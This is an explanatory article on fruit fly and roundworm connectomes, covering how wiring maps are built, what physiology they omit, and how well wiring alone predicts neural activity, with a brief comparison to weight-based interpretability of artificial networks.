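# Fly brain connectomes and what wiring alone predicts about neural activity

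## What a wiring diagram records and what it leaves out

A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses. Researchers trace these maps from electron microscope images of brain tissue. They published the first complete connectome of a larval fruit fly (*Drosophila melanogaster*) brain in 2023 and of an adult brain in 2024. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) described a computer model of the fly's motion vision circuit, with connections taken from earlier partial maps. They did not fit the model to any recordings of neural activity, but its responses largely matched measurements from 26 earlier studies.

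These results bear on a long argument among neuroscientists about how much of a brain's activity follows from its wiring. The question also interests people who study artificial neural networks, because they can inspect every connection in a network and still find it hard to say what the network computes.

### Neurons, synapses and cell types

A neuron is a cell that carries electrical signals. Its input changes the voltage across its membrane. The neuron depolarizes when this voltage rises and hyperpolarizes when it falls. At a chemical synapse, the sending neuron releases a neurotransmitter, which binds to receptors on the receiving neuron and changes its voltage. Excitatory synapses depolarize the receiving neuron and inhibitory synapses hyperpolarize it. Many neurons signal with spikes, which are brief all-or-nothing pulses, but many neurons in the early stages of fly vision do not spike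 and instead release more transmitter as their voltage rises.

A cell type is a group of neurons with the same shape and the same pattern of connections. Types are especially useful in the fly's optic lobes, which play roughly the same role as a mammal's retina. Each of the compound eye's facets, about 700 to 900 in all, has its own column of neurons, and many cell types have exactly one neuron in every column. A modeller can therefore treat the hundreds of neurons in such a type as copies of a single neuron.

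Some visual neurons depolarize more strongly when light increases (ON cells), and others when it decreases (OFF cells). Detecting motion requires a further property, direction selectivity, which is a stronger response to movement in one direction than in the opposite one. In the fly, this property first appears in T4 neurons, which respond to moving bright edges, and T5 neurons, which respond to moving dark edges. Both types have four subtypes, labelled a to d, one for each of the directions up, down, left and right. The neurons that provide input to T4 and T5 are not direction-selective.

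T4c, the subtype that prefers upward motion, shows how direction selectivity can arise. It receives fast excitation from the centre of its small patch of the visual field and slower inhibition from a point just above. A bright edge moving upward reaches the centre first, so the cell depolarizes before the inhibition takes effect. An edge moving downward triggers the inhibition first, but the inhibition is slow, so it arrives with the excitation and cancels much of it. The wiring diagram records the spatial offset between the two inputs but not the delay.

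### What the map contains

*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) reports 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses between them in the adult fly brain. The map gives the shape of each neuron and, for each synapse, one position on the sending neuron and one on the receiving neuron. A single release site in a fly often faces several receiving neurons, and each pairing counts as a separate synapse.

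The synapses from neuron A to neuron B together make up one connection, and their number is its synapse count. Counts below ten are typical, but 15,837 connections have more than a hundred synapses and the largest has over 2,400. Because automatic detection produces some false synapses, Dorkenwald and colleagues ignore connections with fewer than five synapses in their analyses, which leaves about 2.7 million connections.

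The dataset also includes a statistical prediction of which neurotransmitter each neuron releases. This prediction is used to give every connection a provisional sign, excitatory for acetylcholine and inhibitory for GABA and glutamate. The rule has exceptions, as Kyllmann and Keesey (2026) note in *Connectomes*, a review of the field. Glutamate can excite or inhibit in the fly, depending on the receptor, and some neurons release more than one transmitter.

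### What the map omits

The images show the structure of one brain at one moment. They capture little about receptors and ion channels, the molecules that, as Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation*, explain, determine how strong a synapse is and how excitable a neuron is. In 2021 Scheffer and Meinertzhagen, in *A connectome is not enough*, listed at least 15 areas in which neuroscientists would need further work after completing the fly's connectome. For anyone trying to predict neural activity, the main omissions are these:

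- Unitary synapse strength, the effect of a single synapse on the receiving neuron. It varies with how readily the sender releases transmitter and with the receptors on the other side.
- Excitability, which includes the voltage at which a neuron rests and how much input it takes to make the neuron signal.
- Time constants, which describe how fast a neuron's voltage follows its input.
- Most electrical synapses, or gap junctions, through which current flows directly from one cell into its neighbour. The adult fly map has none, and finding them will take sharper images.
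- Neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and the neuropeptides, which can spread beyond the synapse and change how many neurons behave. Only four neurons in the fly are thought to make the peptide SIFamide, while receptors for it occur all over the brain.
- The effects of learning. In the mushroom body, the fly's centre for memory, learning appears to change the strength of existing synapses without adding or removing any, so the synapse counts could be the same before and after.

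These unmeasured properties can be grouped under the name physiology. Synapse count is a partial guide to one of them, connection strength, because a connection with many synapses should be strong, other things being equal. But Kyllmann and Keesey describe the relation between synapse count and functional strength as poorly characterized and not necessarily linear.

A wiring diagram does not show which receptors a neuron has at each synapse, and in T5 those receptors matter. T5's inputs Tm1, Tm2, Tm4 and Tm9 all appear to release acetylcholine, so a difference in transmitter cannot explain why inputs at the base and the tip of its dendrite (the branch that receives them) have different effects. Scheffer and Meinertzhagen thought the most likely explanation was different receptors along the dendrite. Later researchers used the adult fly images to locate the synapses from each input, and physiological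 experiments then showed that two classes of acetylcholine receptor, matched to particular inputs, contribute to T5's selectivity.

### The same wiring with opposite responses

A small calculation shows why unitary strength matters so much. Suppose a neuron receives 10 excitatory synapses from neuron A and 5 inhibitory synapses from neuron B, and that A and B are equally active. Call the unitary strengths *a* and *b*. If a connection's effect is its synapse count times its unitary strength, then, taking the activity of A and B as 1,

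net input = 10*a* − 5*b*

With both strengths at 1, the net input is 10 − 5 = +5, and the neuron depolarizes. If *b* is 3 instead, the net input is 10 − 15 = −5, and the neuron hyperpolarizes. The response changes sign when one of B's synapses has twice the effect of one of A's. If A and B both become active when light increases, the receiving neuron is an ON cell in the first case and an OFF cell in the second, but the connectome is the same in both.

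The wiring still rules out many possibilities. A neuron with no synapses onto this one can affect it only through other neurons or by a route other than chemical synapses. And if B's 5 synapses were absent, the response to A would be positive whatever the value of *a*. Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues make the general point in *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* that the connectome specifies the paths by which neurons can affect each other, but not how strongly they do so in the living animal.

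Grouping neurons by cell type reduces the number of unknowns. Lappalainen and colleagues assumed that all connections from one given type to another have the same strength per synapse. Under this assumption, five synapses from one Mi1 neuron onto a T4 cell have half the effect of ten synapses from another Mi1 onto another T4. But the map doesn't record how strong Mi1 synapses are relative to Tm3 synapses, so five synapses from an Mi1 may have more or less effect than five from a Tm3.

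### Whether structure can reveal function

Sceptics doubt that researchers can infer much from such constraints. *Promisomics and the Short-Circuiting of Mind*, an opinion piece, argues that structure is not a reliable guide to function, because in neurobiology one circuit often serves several functions and several different circuits can often serve the same function. Lappalainen and colleagues accept both premises, but suggest that a circuit's wiring and its task may together determine a mechanism that neither determines alone.

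Wiring has also led to correct predictions. In their review, Kyllmann and Keesey describe how researchers used connectivity to divide the fly's Dm3 neurons into three subtypes, saw that each subtype lines up with one axis of the eye's hexagonal grid, and proposed from the connectome alone that the cells belong to a circuit for seeing shapes. Recordings from living flies later confirmed the proposal. Even so, Kyllmann and Keesey conclude that the connectome has been necessary but rarely sufficient in the field as a whole.

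Part of the disagreement is over what would count as success. Scheffer and Meinertzhagen borrow a standard from engineering, by which people understand a system when they can predict what will happen if someone disables or activates one of its parts. This test is demanding, and researchers have already applied something close to it to one animal.

### The roundworm as the earlier test

Researchers published the wiring of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons, in 1986. A matching map of its signals followed 37 years later. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time with light while recording calcium levels, a proxy for neural activity, in the others. Across 113 animals, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of the possible pairs in the head.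 In 1,310 pairs, the second neuron responded reliably enough to meet a strict statistical criterion. Directly connected pairs were more likely than others to meet this criterion, but a large fraction of them reliably showed no response.

That mismatch alone does not show that the wiring diagram is a poor predictor, because a signal can also travel through intermediate neurons, and several routes can reinforce or cancel one another. So Randi and colleagues simulated the whole network, taking synaptic weights from the connectome, signs from gene expression, and time constants from common assumptions. Neuron pairs with large simulated responses tended to have larger measured responses. Over all pairs, though, R², which is 1 for perfect agreement, was below zero, which means that guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate.

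One possible cause of the poor agreement was that the simulation used the wrong connection strengths and signs. When the researchers fitted these to their measurements, while allowing no connections absent from the map, agreement improved but stayed poor. Another possible cause was signalling outside the wiring. In mutant worms that cannot release neuropeptides normally, the measurements came somewhat closer to the anatomical prediction. The neuron RID has few and weak outgoing synapses, and the simulation predicted that three types of neuron would not respond to it at all. They responded strongly, but in the mutants those responses shrank or vanished. A wider search found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only through signalling outside the wiring. The experiment was also limited because the worms were immobilized and came from a strain less active than normal, and mistaken assumptions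 in the simulation would also have lowered the agreement.

A later preprint, *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, reached a much more favourable result with the same kind of data. Its model is a set of linear equations in which one neuron can influence another only where the connectome has a synapse, but the strengths of those influences are fitted to recordings. In animals left out of the fitting, the model matched the measured responses 92% as well as repeated measurements of those responses matched each other. Models with equally sparse but shuffled wiring did much worse, and adding connections that are not in the connectome did not improve the fit.

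The two studies disagree about how much signalling outside the wiring matters overall, although a model can do well on average and still miss particular pairs of neurons, such as those involving RID. Their main results are compatible, since the worm's wiring predicts its neural activity badly when the physiology is assumed and well when it is fitted to recordings. The shuffled controls show that the wiring contributes to the fitted model's accuracy, but so do the recordings, which a connectome does not include.

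Fitting can also make a model behave realistically for reasons unrelated to its wiring. *The digital sphinx* (2026) joined the worm's connectome to a simulated fly body and trained an artificial network to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one. A worm has no legs, so its wiring cannot be the reason. Realistic behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the connectome in a model produces that behaviour.

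### Weights in artificial networks

Each unit in an artificial neural network multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products, usually adds a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the network performs its task well. Anyone who has the network's file can then read every weight exactly.

In a model of the fly brain, the equivalent of an artificial network's weight is synapse count times unitary strength, with a plus or minus sign. A connectome supplies the count and, with some errors, the sign, but not the unitary strength. An artificial network's file contains the full weight of each connection, along with the constants and the function that each unit applies, so no property of its units or connections is left to measure.

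Some researchers want to explain what artificial neural networks compute from their weights, rather than mainly from their activations on data. This is called weight-based interpretability. The fly interests them because they can check predictions from its detailed connection map against decades of independent recordings. But a failed prediction about the fly may not apply to artificial networks. If it failed only because the unitary connection strengths are unknown, the problem has no counterpart in a network whose weights are all known. A failure that persisted with the strengths known would be more troubling for weight-based interpretability.

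Lappalainen and colleagues tested a version of this comparison on small artificial networks that classify handwritten digits. They treated each network as an unknown brain, copied its connections into a second network and trained the copy on the same task. When they copied only which units connect, the median correlation between the responses of corresponding units was 0.85 in networks with 10% of the possible connections and 0.38 in networks with 80%. When they also copied a noisy estimate of each connection's strength, the median was above 0.9 at every connection density. Approximate weights were thus enough to recover these networks' activity, though explaining what the activity is for is harder.

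## How the larval and adult fly brains were mapped

The synapse counts and signs in a connectome are estimates. To obtain them, researchers image a brain in thin layers, follow each neuron from one image to the next, find its synapses, predict its transmitter and group it with similar cells. Software does most of this work, and people correct its mistakes. Each step adds errors that carry over into any model that uses the connectome.

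### Imaging the tissue

The finest branches of fly neurons are less than 200 nanometres thick, and the gap at a synapse is 10 to 20 nanometres wide, so seeing them takes an electron microscope. In serial-section microscopy, a machine slices the brain and an electron beam passes through each slice. Zheng and colleagues imaged the brain of one seven-day-old female fly this way, and in 2018 they released the images from which the first adult connectome was made. Each pixel is 4 nanometres wide but the slices are 40 nanometres thick, so the images are ten times coarser in depth than in the other two directions.

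Researchers can instead shave the surface of a block of tissue with an ion beam and photograph each newly exposed face, which gives a resolution of 8 nanometres in every direction but is slower and costs more. They used this method for the hemibrain, an earlier map of roughly half of a female fly's brain, and later for a male.

Slices can shift and distort, and it is easy to lose track of a neuron between two images that do not line up. Dorkenwald and colleagues realigned the 2018 images with a neural network that predicts how far each part of a slice has moved, but they could not repair all the damage. On the left side, the lamina, the outermost layer of the optic lobe, had partly torn away from the next layer, so some neurons there are reconstructed less accurately. The images were also mirrored, which a few researchers noticed because the cells of a normally lopsided structure were on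 the wrong side. The labels for left and right are now correct, but published pictures still show the brain reversed.

### Following neurons through the images

In *The connectome of an insect brain*, Winding, Pedigo and colleagues (2023) relied on people to trace the larva's neurons using a program called CATMAID. They added 1,507 neurons to about the same number from earlier studies. The adult brain has about 46 times as many neurons as the larval brain, so Dorkenwald and colleagues started from an automatic segmentation. A neural network marked the boundaries between cells, and other software joined the enclosed regions into neurons. The software sometimes splits one neuron into pieces, which removes synapses from it, and sometimes fuses two neurons, which mixes up their connections.

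Proofreaders then looked for such mistakes in FlyWire, the online project that produced the adult map. Professional teams, members of more than 50 laboratories and volunteers from an online neuron-tracing game spent about 33 person-years on the work. A further round of proofreading on 826 neurons changed little. The old and new versions had an average F1 score of 99.2% by volume, where 100% means they are identical. This score shows that proofreaders agree about the bulk of a neuron, but it is a poor guide to how many synapses are missing.

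The proofreaders concentrated on the thick backbones of neurons and left many thin twigs unattached. Most of the sites where neurons receive input are on twigs, so only 44.7% of the detected receiving sites belong to a proofread neuron, compared with 93.7% of the sending sites. The software found around 130 million synapses, of which 54.5 million, or 42%, link two proofread neurons. Raising the share of receiving sites attached to proofread neurons to 50% would require checking more than 700,000 additional fragments.

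Strong connections survive these losses much better than weak ones. Suppose that each synapse has a 42% chance of appearing in the map, independently of the others. A connection of two synapses would then be missing entirely about 34% of the time (0.58²), but a connection of ten only about 0.4% of the time (0.58¹⁰). A recorded count of five would represent about twelve detected synapses on average. Real losses are neither independent nor uniform, because one missing twig can remove several synapses and attachment rates differ between brain regions. When a model compares synapse counts from two regions, the difference may therefore reflect how thoroughly people proofread each region.

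The larval map is more complete, with 75% of its synaptic sites linked to a neuron. When Winding and colleagues fully proofread ten randomly chosen neurons, 74% of their connections stayed the same, and most of the others became slightly stronger.

### Finding the synapses

People marked the synapses in the larva, but the adult brain needed automatic detection. The FlyWire map uses a neural network that Buhmann and colleagues published in 2021. For each point in the images, the network predicts whether that point is on the receiving side of a synapse and, if so, estimates the direction and distance to the sending side. Its training examples came from only a few brain regions, and it is less accurate on some cell types, particularly sensory neurons. It misses real synapses more often than it detects false ones.

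The five-synapse threshold removes many of the false synapses, because they are usually scattered. *The exponential distance rule-based network model predicts topology* reports that the network's developers put the accuracy of connections at about 95% with that threshold. The right threshold depends on the question. Researchers who analysed FlyWire's optic lobe chose two synapses, because a higher threshold also discards real connections.

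Newer detectors still make many mistakes about individual synapses. In *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025) report that 82% of the synapses their software detected in the male fly were real (its precision) and that it found 81% of the real ones (its recall).

### Predicting the transmitter

A model must also specify whether each connection is excitatory or inhibitory, which depends on the neurotransmitter. Experts cannot reliably identify an insect synapse's transmitter from electron microscope images. Genetic and antibody methods can identify it, but they take weeks per cell type and had covered only about 700 of some 7,000 types in the adult central brain. Eckstein, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster*, trained a neural network to identify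 transmitters from the images.

To train a neural network to identify transmitters from electron microscope images, researchers first located neurons in the images whose transmitter was already known. They cut out a cube of image 640 nanometres wide around each site where these neurons release transmitter, and trained the network to classify each cube as acetylcholine, glutamate, GABA, serotonin, dopamine or octopamine. They tested the network on neurons kept entirely out of the training data, so that it could not succeed by recognizing cells it had already seen. On 40,104 synapses from 185 such neurons, its accuracy averaged 87% across the transmitters.

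Eckstein and colleagues then assumed that each neuron releases only one of these transmitters and assigned it the one the network predicted most often across its synapses. This raised the average accuracy to 94% for neurons with more than 30 sending sites. If the network's mistakes were random, the most common prediction across that many sites would almost never be wrong. The remaining 6% suggests that mistakes cluster in particular neurons, where extra synapses do not help. For example, the network labels Kenyon cells, the most numerous neurons of the mushroom body, as dopaminergic, although they release acetylcholine.

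When applied to the whole adult brain, the method identified the correct transmitter for 91% of the cell types with a known transmitter. It did poorly on serotonin, correctly identifying only 33% of known serotonergic types. It also misclassified several acetylcholine-releasing sensory neurons as serotonergic.

Models usually treat both GABA and glutamate as inhibitory, so confusing one with the other doesn't change the sign of a neuron's connections, but confusing either with acetylcholine reverses the sign of all of them. In the optic lobes, the transmitter predictions were correct for 96% of about 29,000 neurons that release acetylcholine, 91% of about 1,600 that release glutamate and 87% of about 3,600 that release GABA. This was a hard test because the training data contained few optic lobe neurons.

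The assumption that each neuron uses one transmitter is only approximately true. *Single-Cell Transcriptomic Reveals Dual and Multi-Transmitter Use in Neurons Across Metazoans* examines gene expression in 7,102 neurons from the larval brain. Of these, 361 expressed marker genes for both GABA and acetylcholine, and 612 expressed marker genes for both GABA and glutamate. Expressing these genes does not prove that a cell releases both transmitters. But if some cells do release both GABA and acetylcholine, a single sign cannot describe their output.

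### Sorting neurons into types

Cell types let a model share unknown parameters among many neurons, so a wrong grouping forces different neurons to behave alike in the model. In *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*, Schlegel and colleagues (2024) assigned types to the neurons in FlyWire. They began with the types proposed for the hemibrain and predicted that each real type would appear as the same group of neurons on both sides of a second fly's brain.

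Researchers warped the hemibrain and a second fly brain into the same coordinates, scored how similar their neurons were in shape with an algorithm called NBLAST, and reviewed the candidate matches by eye. Where several cell types looked alike, they also compared connections. They estimated that 99% of individual hemibrain neurons had a counterpart of very similar shape in the other brain, but far fewer cell types could be matched. Of 5,235 proposed types, 56% had a clear match, another 13% matched after the researchers merged or split them, and the remaining 32% could not be found.

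Some of these failures arose because the hemibrain cuts off neurons at its edges. More often, the boundaries between similar types seem to have been specific to that half of one brain. The hemibrain team had also split groups when in doubt. Schlegel and colleagues therefore proposed a definition that requires at least two brains, in which neurons form a type only if each one resembles certain neurons in the other brain more closely than it resembles any other neuron in its own brain.

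The resulting catalogue has 8,453 types, of which 4,581 are new, mostly from regions the hemibrain did not cover. It gives a type to 98% of neurons in the central brain and 92% of those in the optic lobes. Later work suggests the types are now fairly stable. When Berg and colleagues matched the male fly to FlyWire, they revised the types of only about 4% of FlyWire's neurons.

### The larval brain

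The larval map covers a fly in its first stage after hatching and contains 3,016 neurons and about 548,000 synapses. Of these neurons, 480 bring signals into the brain and the other 2,536 belong to the brain itself. The larva can learn at this stage, and its circuits keep much the same proportions as it grows.

Winding and colleagues divided each neuron into a dendrite, which mostly receives signals, and an axon, which mostly sends them. About two thirds of the larval brain's synapses run from an axon to a dendrite, the textbook arrangement. About a quarter run from one axon to another, around 6% connect two dendrites, and just under 2% run from a dendrite to an axon. An axon-to-axon synapse may adjust what the receiving neuron sends out without changing what its dendrite takes in. Models that treat a neuron as a single point with one voltage cannot represent this effect.

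Winding and colleagues looked for feedback by simulating signals that spread from each neuron and were more likely to cross connections with more synapses. They called a neuron recurrent if a signal could reach another neuron within five steps and return within five more. By this measure, 41% of brain neurons take part in at least one loop. Loops are most common around the mushroom body. The dopamine neurons that provide its teaching signals get a signal back from an average of 57% of the neurons they reach, compared with 0.1% for Kenyon cells. The simulation treats excitation and inhibition alike, so it finds routes for feedback but can't determine what the feedback does.

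The map also contains many shortcuts. Every output neuron the researchers analysed can receive sensory signals within three steps, and most also receive them by longer routes. Winding and colleagues compare this to artificial neural networks in which some connections skip layers.

The two halves of the brain are closely linked. Most neurons (93%) have a mirror-image partner on the other side, and Kenyon cells make up most of the exceptions. The axon stays on its own side in 61% of neurons, reaches both sides in 24%, and crosses to the other side in 15%. In the simulations, about 80% of neurons received signals from the sense organs of both sides. Neurons whose axons cross over tend to connect to one another, and in 24 mirror-image pairs the two neurons synapse directly onto each other.

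### The adult brain

The adult map has about seven times as many neurons as the hemibrain, which contains about 20,000 roughly complete neurons. It includes both sides of the brain, both optic lobes and the region that receives taste signals from the mouthparts, so researchers can trace pathways from sensory neurons to the neurons that carry signals out of the brain. About 85% of the neurons have all their synapses inside the brain.

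More than half of all the neurons, 77,536, lie entirely within the visual areas. Another 8,053 carry signals from there to the central brain. Although only 524 carry signals the other way, half of all optic lobe neurons receive at least five synapses from them, so a model of the optic lobe alone leaves out an input that reaches many of its cells. Such a model loses little by leaving out the other eye, since only 139 neurons connect the two optic lobes directly.

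A typical neuron in the adult brain receives input from 11 others and sends output to 13, counting only connections of at least five synapses. The extreme case is CT1, an inhibitory neuron of the visual system, which receives input from 5,080 neurons and sends output to 6,399. Different parts of some large fly neurons work partly independently, and Dorkenwald and colleagues suggest that it might be better to represent such a neuron as many small units in a wiring diagram. The map gives the location of every synapse, so modellers can divide CT1 into such units, but the images do not show how independent its parts are.

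### Agreement between hemispheres and between animals

A connectome comes from one animal, but researchers use it to predict recordings from others. Schlegel and colleagues tested how reasonable this is by comparing three half-brains: the left and right sides of FlyWire, and the hemibrain, which came from another fly. They counted all the synapses from one cell type to another. These counts correlated at 0.97 between the two sides of FlyWire and at 0.8 between the two animals.

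These high correlations depend heavily on the strong connections. Only 53% of the connections between cell types in the hemibrain also appeared in FlyWire. Within FlyWire, about 60% of the connections on one side of the brain appeared on the other. A hemibrain connection with a single synapse had a 42% chance of appearing on a given side of FlyWire, while one with more than ten synapses had a chance above 90%. Only 16% of connections are that strong, but they contain about 79% of the synapses. Stronger connections are also more consistent in the larva, where more than 80% of connections with at least five synapses appear on both sides of the brain, as do more than 95% of those with at least ten.

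The same connection can have different synapse counts in the hemibrain and FlyWire. Connections with 30 synapses in the hemibrain have 29 in FlyWire on average, but a quarter of them have fewer than 13 and one in twenty has only one or two. Counts vary less between the left and right sides of FlyWire, where a quarter of the connections with 30 synapses on one side have 21 or fewer on the other.

Reconstruction errors could explain much of this variation. Schlegel and colleagues simulated the effect of missing twigs and faulty synapse detection, and found that these could account for about 65% of the differences between FlyWire's two sides. The remaining differences suggest real biological variation, although the simulation included only the errors they could measure. They advise against treating a difference of 30% or less as meaningful. Whatever the cause, a model's starting weights depend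 to some degree on which fly, and which side of its brain, they come from.

The mushroom body shows how different two healthy brains can be. FlyWire has about 2,590 Kenyon cells on each side and the hemibrain has 1,917. One type of Kenyon cell is almost twice as numerous in FlyWire, but each cell of that type receives input from fewer than six odour channels on average, compared with almost nine in the hemibrain. Each also receives less inhibition, so the ratio of excitation to inhibition, which matters to the circuit as a whole, is about the same in both brains.

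### Maps of the visual system and the whole nervous system

FlyWire covers the brain of one female fly. Three later maps add data from a male and from the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord.

Nern and colleagues (2025), in *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system*, mapped the right optic lobe of a male fly and catalogued its cell types. Lappalainen and colleagues had to rely on partial reconstructions of this region for their visual-system model. Nern and colleagues also assigned transmitters. The optic lobe is well suited to this because its cell types repeat many times, which gives the software many examples, and because gene expression studies had already identified the transmitters of dozens of them. But there is still no robust method for detecting which neurons signal with peptides.

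*Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (2026) maps the brain and nerve cord of one female fly together. Earlier maps of the two parts came from different animals, so researchers had to match the neurons that run through the neck, and had matched only a minority. With the neck intact, the researchers could trace routes between the brain, the nerve cord and the body. To estimate how strongly one neuron might influence another, they used a linear model in which each connection's weight is its share of the receiving neuron's synapses. The strongest influences on motor neurons generally came from sensory neurons in the same part of the body. The neurons that run through the neck appear to coordinate these local loops. The estimates ignore whether connections are excitatory or inhibitory, and the researchers describe them as no substitute for experiments.

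Berg and colleagues mapped the whole central nervous system of the male fly whose optic lobe Nern and colleagues had described. *Cell* published the work in September 2026 as *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. The 2025 preprint reports 11,691 cell types and the first synapse-level comparison of male and female fly brains. The team found 262 types only in the male, 69 only in the female and 114 that differ visibly in shape between the sexes. These types are concentrated in the higher centres of the brain. In the optic lobe, 98.8% of the male's neurons belong to types also found in females, so the animal's sex should matter little to most models of early vision.

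| Map | Coverage | Neurons | Proofreading, in person-years | Detected synapses with both neurons identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlyWire | Female brain | 139,255 | 33 | 42% |
| Brain and cord | Female brain and nerve cord, without the lamina | 155,916 | 38.6 | 18% |
| Male | Male brain and nerve cord | 166,691 | 44 | 40% |

The brain-and-cord map is the least complete of the three by this measure, mainly because only 23% of its receiving sites belong to an identified cell. Its synapse counts between cell types still agree well with those of other maps once the researchers adjust for differences in the totals.

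Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* gives the male map 125 million synapses, more than twice FlyWire's 54.5 million, although it has only about 20% more neurons. The nerve cord contributes some of the extra synapses, but much of the difference probably comes from the images and the detection software, so raw synapse counts are not directly comparable between the maps. Researchers can partly correct for this by dividing each connection's count by the total input to the receiving neuron or cell type. When Schlegel and colleagues did this for FlyWire and the hemibrain, connections were almost as reproducible between the two animals as between the two sides of one brain. Connections that supplied at least 0.9% of a cell type's input had a better than 90% chance of appearing again.

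## Predictions made from the wiring without training

Researchers can make predictions from a connectome even though it leaves out most of the physiology. Some trace a neuron's inputs back to the sense organs to predict what it should respond to. Others assume the same simple physiology for every neuron and simulate the network. Neither approach involves training, so a correct prediction is fairly direct evidence that the wiring shapes the response.

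### Tracing the inputs to visual neurons

Physiologists have recorded the visual responses of fewer than 20% of the 200 or more cell types in the fly's optic lobe. A neuron's receptive field is the part of the visual field where a stimulus makes the neuron respond. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) derived the receptive fields of Dm3 cells from their inputs when nobody had recorded from them.

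Dm3's main input is Tm1, a type with one neuron in each column of the optic lobe. Earlier recordings showed that a Tm1 neuron responds to a spot about as wide as the view of a single facet. For each Dm3 cell, Seung counted the synapses from every Tm1 neuron and plotted the counts at those neurons' positions on the eye's hexagonal grid. If a Dm3 cell simply adds up its inputs, this plot approximates its receptive field.

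The Dm3 input maps were narrow strips, about four times as long as they were wide. A typical Dm3 cell stretches across many columns but receives strong Tm1 input from only three, which lie in a row. The strips of the three Dm3 subtypes line up with the three axes of the grid. Seung therefore predicted that Dm3 cells are OFF cells and that each subtype prefers bars and edges at its own orientation. Three of Dm3's main targets, TmY4, TmY9q and TmY9q⊥, also have elongated input maps, each roughly at right angles to that of one Dm3 subtype.

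The connections among these six types resemble circuits that neuroscientists proposed for the mammalian visual cortex more than 40 years ago. Dm3 cells, which are probably inhibitory, mostly synapse onto cells that respond best to other orientations, which could sharpen those cells' tuning. TmY cells, which are probably excitatory, mostly synapse onto cells of their own type. If part of a line is faint or broken, the cell responding to that part could then be excited by neighbours that respond to the rest of the line.

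Predictions become less certain when a signal passes through several neurons. Seung assumed that Tm1 signals arriving through an intermediate neuron can change a cell's response but cannot start one. This assumption is safe if the intermediate neuron is inhibitory. If it is excitatory and its synapses are strong enough, the indirect signal alone could make the cell respond, and the true receptive field would be longer than predicted.

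In some cases the prediction depends on a neuron's threshold, the amount of input it needs before it responds. LC10ev neurons, which carry signals from the optic lobe to the central brain, receive input from TmY9q and TmY9q⊥ at slightly different positions in the visual field. With a low threshold, an LC10ev neuron would respond to a line at either orientation. With a high threshold, it would need lines at both orientations at once, so it would detect corners or T-junctions. The connectome does not include the threshold, so Seung left both possibilities open.

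LC15 neurons receive input from all three TmY types, which suggests that they respond to bars at any orientation. Existing recordings are consistent with this, but they were available before Seung made the prediction. Published accounts differ on whether anyone has confirmed the tuning of the Dm3 and TmY cells. Kyllmann and Keesey report that recordings confirmed the circuit for seeing shapes, but *Connectome-Based Modelling Reveals Orientation Maps in the Drosophila Optic Lobe* (Liew, Lin and colleagues, 2026) states that the only direct physiological evidence of orientation selectivity in the fly comes from T4 and T5.

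In *Connectomic reconstruction predicts visual features used for navigation*, Garner, Kind and colleagues (2024) traced a longer route from the optic lobe through three successive classes of neuron to the fly's internal compass. In one channel, each neuron of the second class collects input from cells that look in the same horizontal direction but at different heights. Such a neuron should respond to a vertical bar, or to an object's horizontal position but not to its height. Another channel begins at the upper rim of the eye, where photoreceptors detect the polarization of skylight. Garner and colleagues confirmed some of their predictions with recordings.

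### The connectome as a linear system

Pospisil and colleagues searched the whole brain for important circuits without choosing any neurons in advance. They treated the brain as a linear system, in which each neuron's activity is a weighted sum of all the neurons' activity one time step earlier:

r(t + 1) = W r(t)

Here r(t) is the list of every neuron's activity at step t, and W is a table with one weight for each ordered pair of neurons. Pospisil and colleagues set the size of each weight to the synapse count times a common scaling factor. The weight is positive or negative depending on the sending neuron's predicted neurotransmitter.

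Some patterns of activity are simply multiplied by a fixed number at each step. These patterns are the eigenvectors of W, and the number for each pattern is its eigenvalue, λ. Suppose that two neurons inhibit each other with a weight of −0.5. If both start at 1, both are at −0.5 after one step and at 0.25 after two. Each step multiplies both neurons' activity by −0.5, so this pattern is an eigenvector with an eigenvalue of −0.5. After t steps, such a pattern is λᵗ times its starting value. Patterns with the largest eigenvalues, ignoring the sign, therefore last longest and should affect the brain most.

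In the fly, the most persistent patterns involve few neurons. Among the top ten, about 50 neurons on average account for 75% of a pattern's strength. This rises to about 500 neurons for patterns ranked 10th to 100th, and to about 1,500, or just over 1% of the brain, for those ranked 100th to 1,000th. Because most of these patterns overlap little, Pospisil and colleagues concluded that the fly's brain activity comes from many small circuits that operate largely independently. No small group of circuits dominates, since the 1,000th eigenvalue is about a tenth as large as the first.

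The top pattern involves four types of inhibitory neuron in the region that processes motion. Pospisil and colleagues simulated these neurons without letting their activity fall below zero. Two of the neurons stayed active when back-to-front motion appeared to one eye, but were much less active when it appeared to both. The circuit could therefore compare motion between the eyes. Researchers studying the optic lobe had recently analysed the same circuit by other means. The 45th pattern involves neurons that each respond to a different part of the visual field and all inhibit one another. In simulations, the neuron with the strongest input silenced the rest, so this circuit could select one location to pass on to the fly's navigation centre.

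These circuits are hypotheses, because the calculation assumes that every synapse has the same strength and that every neuron is equally likely to receive outside input. The leading patterns changed little when the researchers added modest errors to the weights, but lower-ranked patterns were less stable.

Pospisil and colleagues propose replacing the assumed weights with measured effects, and they call the full set the effectome. An experimenter would stimulate some neurons with a randomly flickering laser and record from others. Correlations between recorded neurons alone would not show that one affects the other, because an unrecorded neuron may drive both. But the laser flickers at random, so its flicker is unrelated to the unrecorded neuron's activity. If the flicker shows up in a neuron the laser does not stimulate, it must have arrived through the neurons the laser does stimulate.

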